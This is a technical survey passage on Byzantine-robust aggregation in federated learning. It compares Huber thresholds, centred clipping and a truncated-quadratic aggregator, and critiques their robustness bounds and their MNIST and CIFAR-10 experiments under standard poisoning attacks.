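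### A Huber threshold from the dimension and the sample size

A server can also keep a simple rule and set its threshold according to the gradient's dimension. In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023) choose the estimate that minimises the sum of the Huber losses of its distances to the updates. An update within distance T of the estimate pulls on it with strength equal to that distance, and any update farther away pulls with strength T. As in the setting of Yin and colleagues, each of n workers computes a gradient from its own m data points, N = nm in total.

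They proved that the method works if T is of order

√((d/m) · ln(N/p))

where p is the allowed probability of failure. The first factor is the typical honest distance, since averaging m data points reduces the spread in each coordinate in proportion to 1/√m. The logarithm raises the threshold above nearly all honest distances. Without attackers the rule therefore acts almost exactly like the average, and each attacker can pull with a force of at most T.

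Unlike the trimming fraction, this threshold does not depend on the number of attackers. Setting it still requires knowing how noisy the gradients are, because the constant in front of the formula depends on their spread and the theorem proves only that suitable constants exist.

For strongly convex objectives, the final error is at most of order

[δ / √(m(1 − 2δ)) + 1/√N] · √(d · ln(N/p))

With the dimension fixed and δ small, this matches the best possible rate of Yin and colleagues up to logarithms. It also worsens less than the trimmed mean when there are many attackers. At δ = 0.4, its factor of 1/√(1 − 2δ) is 2.2, while the trimmed mean's factor of 1/(1 − 2δ) is 5. Its weakness is the √d factor, which comes from the threshold, because f workers that each pull with force T can move the estimate by about δT.

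Zhao and colleagues name this as their method's only drawback. Strong rules avoid the growth, but as attackers become fewer, their error falls only in proportion to √δ, while the Huber rule's falls in proportion to δ. With 1% attackers, these factors are 0.1 for strong rules and 0.01 for the Huber rule. Zhao and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no method for gradients with this kind of tail can combine polynomial running time, the best dependence on δ and an error factor that is constant in d.

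#### The experiments

The first test was a linear regression with 50 coefficients and 10,000 data points, divided among 500 workers, of whom 20% were Byzantine. The second was a small neural network with 32 hidden units trained on the MNIST digits, again with 500 workers. The thresholds were T = 1 and T = 0.2. The other rules were given the exact number of attackers, an advantage they would rarely have in practice.

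The tests used four attacks. One reversed the signs of gradients, and the others were designed against Krum, the trimmed mean and the Huber rule. The Huber rule did well under all four. Krum failed in both tests under the attack designed against it. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, the trimmed mean did much worse than the Huber rule in the regression, but on MNIST the trimmed mean and the median were only slightly behind. When the share of attackers rose to 40% on MNIST, the trimmed mean and the median fell well behind under the attacks on the trimmed mean and the Huber rule, as the theory predicts for the trimmed mean.

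The thresholds in these tests do not follow the theory closely. Each worker in the regression had 20 data points, so near the solution the noise in its gradient has a length of at least √(50/20) ≈ 1.6. With T = 1, nearly every honest update is beyond the threshold, which makes the rule almost the same as the geometric median. The formula would give T ≈ 5.5 with a constant of 1 and p = 5%. The good regression results therefore support a rule close to the geometric median more than they support the threshold formula.

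One competitor, a variant of the geometric median, did much worse under the attack on the trimmed mean. It first averages the workers' gradients in random groups, and with 100 attackers the standard setting is 201 groups of two or three workers. A single attacker contaminates a group, so about 42% of the groups were contaminated although only 20% of the workers were attackers. When 40% of the workers were attackers, most groups were single workers, so the contaminated share rose only to 46%, and the variant did relatively well.

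The attack on the Huber rule was also weaker than it could have been. Each Byzantine worker added a vector of length T in the harmful direction to its own honest gradient, so the gradient's noise used up part of the pull. With a noise length of 1.6 and T = 1, only about 53% of the pull is in the harmful direction. A worker that sent a huge vector in that direction would have the full pull, almost twice as much.

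#### Unequal and different workers

In practice some workers hold far more data than others. The gradient of a worker with many data points should lie close to the rest, so a large distance is suspicious. For a worker with few data points it is normal. Zhao and colleagues therefore give worker i, with mᵢ data points, its own threshold

Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√mᵢ

and multiply its loss by mᵢ. Here M is of order σ₁√(d · ln(N/p)), where σ₁ is the spread of a single data point's gradient, and T₀ can be as large as M√(n/N). A worker's greatest pull is mᵢTᵢ, so one with four times as much data can pull between two and four times as hard.

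They proved that unequal shares of data do not worsen the error rate when there are few attackers. Here δ is the larger of the fraction of workers that are Byzantine and the fraction of the data they hold. If the server relies on workers to report how much data they have, a Byzantine worker can increase its weight by exaggerating.

To test the rule, they cut the shuffled training data at random points, which gave the workers very uneven shares. On MNIST the average was 120 images per worker, but about one worker in 20 had six or fewer, and one in 20 had more than 360. With Tᵢ = 2/√mᵢ and 20% attackers, the Huber rule did almost as well as with equal shares, while the other rules lost accuracy. This setting leaves out T₀ and gives a worker with 120 images a threshold of 0.18, close to the 0.2 used in the earlier test.

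When data distributions differ between workers, the bound gains two terms. One shrinks as workers are added. The other is proportional to δ · d · ln(N/p) times the spread between workers, so it grows with d rather than √d, and more data per worker does not reduce it. The Huber rule still did better than the others in a regression where each worker's true coefficients differed slightly from the common ones, which is the mild heterogeneity the method is meant for.

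### Choosing a clipping radius

Centred clipping, the aggregator of Karimireddy and colleagues, is closely related to the vector Huber rule. It works like self-centred clipping, except that a server does the averaging and the reference point is usually the result of the previous round. When its threshold, the clipping radius τ, is very large, the result is the plain average, and as τ goes to zero, the result approaches the reference point. The original theory requires the honest variance, which is seldom available to the server, so τ has to be set in some other way.

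The simplest choice is a fixed radius, such as the 0.1 that Schroth and colleagues used in some of their runs of self-centred clipping. Attackers cannot change it, and ten attackers among 100 workers can shift the result by at most 0.01 per step. But the radius stays the same as gradients change size during training. If the true gradient moves by a distance of 1 from one round to the next, a server with τ = 0.1 needs at least ten steps to follow.

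A fixed radius also rules out a finite robustness coefficient κ. If all honest workers send the same vector, their variance is zero, but the attackers can still shift the result by 0.01, so no finite multiple of the variance bounds the error. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists centred clipping among the rules without a finite coefficient. The paper's method applies momentum on the server, after aggregation. One test on MNIST combined this method with several aggregators and four attacks designed to get past such rules. Centred clipping was the only aggregator that reached high accuracy under all four attacks, though it learned more slowly than Krum under two of them. Krum collapsed under "A Little Is Enough", and the trimmed mean collapsed under that attack and one other. A finite κ therefore does not guarantee good training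 results, and centred clipping achieved them in this test without one.

Another way to set the cut-off is to use a known bound on the noise. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour during training. One of its aggregators, the median-filtered mean, is a vector Talwar rule with a safe starting point. It looks for an update that has more than half of all updates within a distance 𝒯/2, then averages all updates within 𝒯 of that one. If no such update exists, it returns zero.

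They assume that no honest gradient is ever more than V away from the true one, and for gradients averaged over N examples they set

𝒯 = 2V · √(8 · ln(16n²R)) / √N

where R is the number of training rounds. As with the Huber threshold, the fraction of attackers does not appear. The squared error is then of order (V²/N)(δ² + 1/n), which improves on the δ + 1/n of the best rules with a finite κ. The constants are large, however. With 17 workers and 1,000 rounds 𝒯 is about 22V/√N, so two attackers just inside the cut-off can shift the average by about 2.6V/√N, more than the largest possible error of a single honest gradient when N = 1. Dorfman and colleagues used the trimmed mean and the median in their main experiments.

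An adaptive radius is recalculated from the updates in every round, so it adjusts as the gradients change. It also gives attackers a second way to influence the result. Suppose the server used the average distance of the updates as its radius, and 19 honest workers were at a distance of 1. One attacker at a distance of 1,000 would raise the radius to 51, and its clipped update would still move the average by 2.5. At a distance of a million, it could move the average by 2,500, so clipping would no longer limit the attacker's influence. Schroth and colleagues cite a finding by the inventors of self-centred clipping that an adaptive radius generally works better, and a warning by Raynal and colleagues that Byzantine agents can manipulate it. The damage that huge values did in Schroth and colleagues' own regression fits this warning.

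Setting the radius from the ranking of the distances limits this manipulation. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* sorts the distances from the current estimate and uses the 2f-th largest as the radius. With 20 workers and f = 4, that is the eighth largest. If the four attackers stay close to the centre, the radius is the eighth largest honest distance, and if they go far away, it is the fourth largest. The attackers can move the radius between these two values but no higher. With 10,000 parameters and similar data, the honest distances differ by only a few per cent, so this gains the attackers almost nothing.

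The server then adds up the clipped differences, divides by n − f, moves the estimate by the result and repeats. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the honest average by at most 2f/(n − f), apart from a contribution from the honest variance, and the final robustness coefficient is

κ = 2f/(n − 3f)

For 20 workers and four attackers, the starting error halves with each step and κ is 1. This κ is below the trimmed mean's published bound of 2.67 but above its exact value of 0.33. The guarantee requires fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine, and the server must be given f. If f is set to four but there are eight attackers, the eighth largest distance can be an attacker's, and the attackers can make the radius as large as they like.

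## The truncated-quadratic aggregator

Clipping shortens a distant update but still counts it. The truncated-quadratic aggregator, which dates from July 2026, drops it. The server looks for the estimate v that minimises the sum, over all updates xᵢ, of

min(‖xᵢ − v‖², τ²)/2

This is the loss of the vector Talwar rule, so any minimizer v is the average of the updates within distance τ of v. The threshold τ comes from the fraction of attackers instead of an efficiency target.

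### The threshold

The designers of the rule set

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (D² + V)

where D is the distance from the current estimate to the honest workers' average, and V is the honest variance, the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. The sum D² + V is the honest updates' mean squared distance from the current estimate. For normal updates V is about σ²d, so the threshold grows with the number of parameters as it should.

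The formula balances the error from accepting Byzantine updates against the error from rejecting honest ones. Suppose the server replaces each rejected update with the current estimate, so that it always divides by n. Each accepted Byzantine update lies within τ of the estimate, so together they shift the result by at most δτ. Rejecting honest updates shifts it by at most (1 − δ)(D² + V)/τ, because any distance u greater than τ is less than u²/τ. Increasing τ raises the first bound and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula for τ.

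At this threshold, the server rejects at most f honest updates. If more than f lay beyond τ, their squared distances alone would sum to more than the total for all honest workers.

The table shows the threshold for three fractions of attackers, with the estimate at the honest average (D = 0). The last two columns show the results of applying the rule to a single coordinate with normal updates.

| Attackers | τ² / (D² + V) | τ | Honest inputs rejected | Efficiency |
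|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.36√V | 0.001% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 4 | 2√V | 4.6% | 74% |
| 45% | 1.22 | 1.11√V | 27% | 25% |

The threshold narrows as the number of attackers grows. With few attackers it is wide, and the rule is close to the plain average. If there is only one attacker and the estimate is at the honest average, the server never rejects an honest update, because τ is √(n − 1) · √V and none of the n − 1 honest updates can lie more than √(n − 2) · √V from their own average. In one coordinate, the formula gives Talwar's 2.7955 for 11% attackers.

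With many parameters and similar data, honest updates all lie almost exactly √V from their average, so the server accepts them even with a threshold of 1.11√V. When workers hold different data, a threshold this narrow can exclude honest updates. Suppose nine of 20 workers are attackers, and ten of the 11 honest workers send the same update while the eleventh sends a different one. That last update lies 3.2√V from the honest average, so the server rejects it.

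### Why clipping and Huber aggregation are the same rule

The designers begin by arguing that centred clipping and Huber aggregation are equivalent. They use convex conjugates, a technique for rewriting a loss as the minimum of a simpler expression over an extra variable. For a vector r, the Huber loss is

min over o of ‖r − o‖²/2 + τ‖o‖

where o is the part of r that the server writes off as an outlier. Applying this to every difference xᵢ − v gives a procedure with two alternating steps:

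1. Keep v fixed and choose the best oᵢ for each update. Within τ of v, the best oᵢ is zero. Farther out, it is the part of xᵢ − v beyond length τ, so what remains is xᵢ − v clipped to length τ.
2. Keep the oᵢ fixed and choose the best v. This is the average of xᵢ − oᵢ, which equals the old v plus the average of the clipped differences.

The second step is the centred clipping update. Repeating the two steps lowers the Huber loss to its minimum from any starting point. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (February 2026) had already described clipping as gradient descent on the Huber loss.

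The equivalence holds only for repeated steps, and Karimireddy and colleagues take a single step by default. The distinction may matter little in practice, since final accuracy in their tests on CIFAR-10 images hardly changed between one, three and five steps. Their guarantee for repeated clipping is much weaker than later ones. It covers at most 10% attackers and limits the squared error to 4,000δ times the mean squared distance between two honest updates, which is roughly 400V with 5% attackers. They note that they did not try to optimise the constants.

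The truncated-quadratic loss has the same form, except that the penalty τ‖o‖ becomes a constant τ²/2 for any nonzero o. Removing part of an update then incurs the same penalty as removing all of it, so the server either keeps an update whole or drops it.

### Drift from the correct answer

Suppose that 16 honest updates all lie well within τ of their average and that four attackers send enormous vectors in the same direction. If the clipping procedure starts at the honest average, which is the ideal answer, the honest differences cancel and each attacker contributes a vector of length τ, so the first step moves the estimate by 4τ/20 = 0.2τ. Further steps move it to a distance of τ/4 from the honest average, where the honest differences balance the attackers' clipped vectors. The truncated-quadratic rule rejects the four attackers' vectors, so its estimate stays at the honest average.

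In general, the clipped estimate settles at a distance of fτ/(n − f) from the honest average. This bias grows with the number of attackers. It also grows with heterogeneity, because τ has to be wide enough to cover the differences among honest updates. Momentum does not remove the part of the bias due to heterogeneity.

If the Huber rule uses the threshold formula above, then τ = 2√(D² + V) in the example, and setting D = τ/4 gives D² = V/3. This is exactly f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues proved that f/(n − 2f) is the lowest κ any aggregator can have, so no rule can guarantee a smaller bias against every attack.

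The truncated-quadratic rule has the same weakness. If the four attackers place their vectors just inside the cut-off τ, the server accepts them at full length, and the forces balance at the same D² = V/3. The attack requires more precision than under Huber aggregation, where vectors at any distance beyond τ produce this shift, because the truncated-quadratic rule ignores vectors beyond τ.

### The robustness coefficient

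The designers prove that, after enough passes, the rule satisfies

κ ≤ 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

for any δ below one half, and they give the same bound for Huber aggregation. The bound therefore offers no evidence that the new rule is better in the worst case. Any advantage has to come from the attacks that actually occur, and in particular from distant updates.

| 20 workers | Bound for both rules | Huber with a radius set by rank | Lowest possible |
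|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 attackers | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 attackers | 359 | no guarantee | 4.5 |

The third column uses the rank-based radius from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. The shared bound is therefore loose for a well-tuned Huber rule, although it covers up to half the workers instead of a third.

The designers call their rule order-optimal because for small δ its κ is proportional to δ, as is the lower limit. That comparison ignores constant factors, which are large. With five attackers among 20 workers, the bound on the permanent training error is about 4,300 times the lower limit they cite.

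The rule can also do worse than Huber aggregation from a bad starting point. In a one-coordinate example, 13 honest workers send −4, three honest workers send −15 and four attackers send 13. If the server starts at 0, the formula gives τ = 14.9. The server rejects the three values at −15 and averages the rest to exactly 0, so it stops. The honest average is −6.06, so the squared error is about 2V. From the same start, the Huber rule with the rank-based radius settles at −4, with a squared error of 0.23V. The truncated-quadratic rule also gives −4 if it starts at the median.

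This example is within the stated bound of 4V, but it does not fit the proof's intermediate step, in which each pass multiplies D by at most δ + √(δ(1 − δ)) and adds at most √(δ(1 − δ)V). With 20% attackers, repeated passes should then bring the squared error down to V. The two harms in the balancing argument add up to twice the step's bound, whereas clipping with half the threshold stays within it. The intermediate step therefore seems to hold for clipping but not for a hard cut-off.

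### A one-step version

*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* uses almost the same cut-off for asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. The paper calls its rule the centred truncated mean. Before a round starts, the server fixes an anchor and a radius R. An update within R of the anchor counts in full, and one farther away is replaced by the anchor. The radius is R = √(S/δ), where S is a bound on the honest updates' mean squared distance from the anchor. With 20% attackers, R is 2.24√S, compared with 2√S under the truncated-quadratic formula.

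The squared error is at most 10δS on average if the honest updates are independent. Because the radius is fixed in advance, attackers cannot widen it with the updates they send in that round. But the error depends on how good the anchor is, and there are no further passes to correct it. Some such anchor is necessary, since the same paper proves that a rule that transforms each update separately and averages the results cannot be robust without outside information.

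### Estimating the threshold

The server knows neither D nor V, so it uses the coordinate-wise median in place of the honest average, and the sum of the squared MAD over all coordinates in place of V. On MNIST, this version was about as accurate as one given the true values, across different numbers of attackers and levels of heterogeneity.

The scale estimate leaves out the factor 1.4826, so on normal data the squared MAD is about 0.455σ² and the cut-off is only two-thirds of its intended width. If the location estimate starts at the median, the cut-off for 20% attackers is about 1.35√V instead of 2√V. It falls below √V for more than about 31% attackers and is 0.75√V for 45%. When the cut-off is below √V, every honest update would lie beyond it if the model has many parameters and the data are similar.

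Distant attackers partly undo this error because they inflate the MAD. If 30% of the workers send huge values on the same side in every coordinate, the raw MAD rises from 0.67σ to 1.24σ, and the cut-off becomes 1.9σ√d. Honest updates lie about 1.15σ√d from the shifted median, so the server accepts them all. Attackers who hide among the honest updates do not widen the cut-off this way.

The formula also requires δ. The designers prove that the rule stays robust if the server overestimates f, as long as its guess is below n/2, but κ grows with the guess. With 20 workers and four attackers, guessing nine raises the bound from 4 to 359. The designers still suggest always using the largest possible value, (n − 1)/2 rounded down, and in their tests this gave about the same accuracy as the true f. The trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks in the same comparison.

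Underestimating the number of attackers is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose that four of 20 workers are attackers just inside the cut-off and that the server has the exact values of D and V. If the server is set for two attackers, the squared error rises from 0.33V to 1.29V. If it is set for one, the error has no limit, because each shift of the estimate widens the threshold enough to allow a larger shift.

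### The MNIST experiments

The main experiments trained a small image classifier on MNIST with 20 workers for 1,500 rounds, with a momentum of 0.99. A parameter ρ set the heterogeneity: a share 1 − ρ of the images was distributed to the workers at random, and the rest were sorted by digit and distributed in order. At ρ = 0.5, half of each worker's images therefore came from one or two digits.

The attackers used six attacks:

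- Gaussian noise.
- "A Little Is Enough", which hides within the honest spread.
- Bit flipping, which reverses the gradient.
- Label flipping, which trains on wrong labels.
- Mimic, in which attackers copy an honest worker.
- Inner-product manipulation, which sends a negative multiple of the honest average.

The competing rules included maximum correntropy, which gives an update less weight the farther away it is. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy, in per cent, across the six attacks.

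| Rule | f = 5, ρ = 0.5 | f = 6, ρ = 0.5 | f = 7, ρ = 0.5 | f = 6, ρ = 0.6 | f = 6, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Median | 88.1 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 9.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9 | 75.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| Krum | 12.6 | 50.3 | 65.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Geometric median | 21.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Maximum correntropy | 13.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
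| Huber | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

At ρ = 0.7 every rule except the truncated quadratic fell to the level of random guessing under at least one attack.

Comparing rules by their worst result across six attacks favors a rule that never fails completely, but it does not show the attacks under which Huber aggregation was better. The next table compares the two rules at ρ = 0.5.

| Attack | Huber, f = 5 | Truncated quadratic, f = 5 | Huber, f = 7 | Truncated quadratic, f = 7 |
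|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 95.9 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Mimic | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 96.7 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Label flipping | 97.2 | 96.3 | 86.9 | 96.8 |
| Bit flipping | 9.8 | 95.8 | 9.8 | 95.4 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 32.3 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 96.5 |

Huber aggregation was more accurate under the two attacks that stay close to the honest updates. Its lead under "A Little Is Enough" grew from 0.8 points with five attackers to 2.8 with seven. This is probably because the narrowing threshold makes the truncated-quadratic rule discard more of the honest updates that differ for good reason, while Huber aggregation only shortens them.

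#### The two attacks that broke Huber aggregation

When the workers hold similar data, even the plain average should survive some of them reversing their gradients. With five attackers out of 20, the average would still point the right way at half its length. The experiment's data split may explain the collapse. Each worker had 3,000 images, half of them sorted by digit, so about two workers shared the sorted images of each digit. If both were attackers, the five attackers together held 3,750 images of that digit and the honest workers only 2,250. An average would then train the model to get that digit wrong, and a rule that only clips the attackers' gradients may do the same.

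The designers scaled up the inner-product attack. In an earlier paper, attackers sent −0.1 times the honest average. The designers left that version out because the plain average can handle it, keeping 72.5% of its length with five attackers. They raised the size of the multiple to 3(n − f)/f for f attackers among n participants. This is 9 for five attackers and 5.6 for seven, enough to reverse the plain average. (Their printed formula has two minus signs that cancel, presumably a misprint.) The larger multiple suits a rule that rejects distant updates, because it puts the malicious updates farther from the honest ones.

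The Huber results under this attack are also odd. Accuracy rose from 32% with five attackers to 81% with seven, while the size of each attacking vector fell. With five attackers, accuracy varied by 47 points between runs, so some runs trained normally and others failed. The size of a distant vector should make no difference under a Huber rule with a fixed threshold. The pattern suggests that the attackers inflated the threshold, or that the ten passes allowed to each iterative rule were too few to recover from a bad start. The collapse may be due as much to how the Huber rule was set up as to its loss function.

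Earlier tests favoured clipping. The Huber rule of Zhao and colleagues withstood reversed gradients, and Karimireddy and colleagues found centred clipping to be the best rule in almost every test, including one with an inner-product attack by 11 of 25 workers. The workers held similar data in both sets of tests.

### CIFAR-10 and combined attacks

On CIFAR-10 images, with 25 workers, four attackers and ρ = 0.4, the lowest accuracy was 68.2% for the truncated-quadratic rule, 53.3% for the geometric median, 51.2% for the median, 46.8% for the trimmed mean and 42.2% for the Huber rule. Several entries in the published worst-case column are not the lowest in their row. The trimmed mean is listed at 62.0%, but its accuracy under inner-product manipulation was 46.8%. Correcting these entries increases the truncated-quadratic rule's lead. Huber aggregation again improved as the number of attackers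 rose and their vectors shrank, from 11.3% with two attackers to 35.8% with three and 42.2% with four.

The competing rules were also tested with nearest neighbour mixing as a pre-processing step. Most of them were then more robust on MNIST at ρ = 0.5, but they failed under the inner-product attack once ρ passed 0.8. In a last test, attackers used different attacks at the same time, and the truncated-quadratic rule stayed well ahead with either 6 or 12 attackers among 25 workers.

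### Hidden and distant attackers

No rule can be best against both hidden and distant attackers. Yi, You and colleagues (2023) show this in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* with 11 updates, seven honest and four Byzantine. The Byzantine updates lie among the honest ones in a "sneak" attack and surround them in a "siege" attack. The same 11 points can be either case, depending on which four are Byzantine. A rule that does better than the plain average in one case does worse in the other, and the server cannot tell the cases apart unless it knows how widely honest updates spread.

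Their own aggregator drops a fixed number of updates instead of using a radius. For each update, the server finds its n − f nearest updates, counting itself, and sums the squared distances to them. It then averages the group with the smallest sum. The proved κ equals the published bound for the trimmed mean, which is 2.67 for four attackers among 20 workers.

To get round the dilemma, Yi and colleagues let the workers vote between two models. The server builds one from the average of the updates in the tightest group and the other from the average of the updates outside a tight group of f. Each worker tests both on fresh data and votes for the one with the lower loss. With 14 attackers among 35 workers holding similar handwritten characters, the lowest accuracy over six attacks was 62% for the best voting method and 20% for centred clipping, the next best rule. Under one attack, the plain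 average reached 79% and clipping 26%, but under another the plain average fell to 0%. Voting requires an extra exchange of models in every round and an honest majority whose data can show which model is better. The test used batches of three images and no momentum, which makes hidden attacks easier.

None of the six attacks on the truncated-quadratic rule places malicious updates just inside the cut-off, where the rule is weakest. If seven of the 20 workers are attackers, and the server knows D and V and accepts every honest update, such an attack would shift the estimate by 1.08√V, which is more than the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average.
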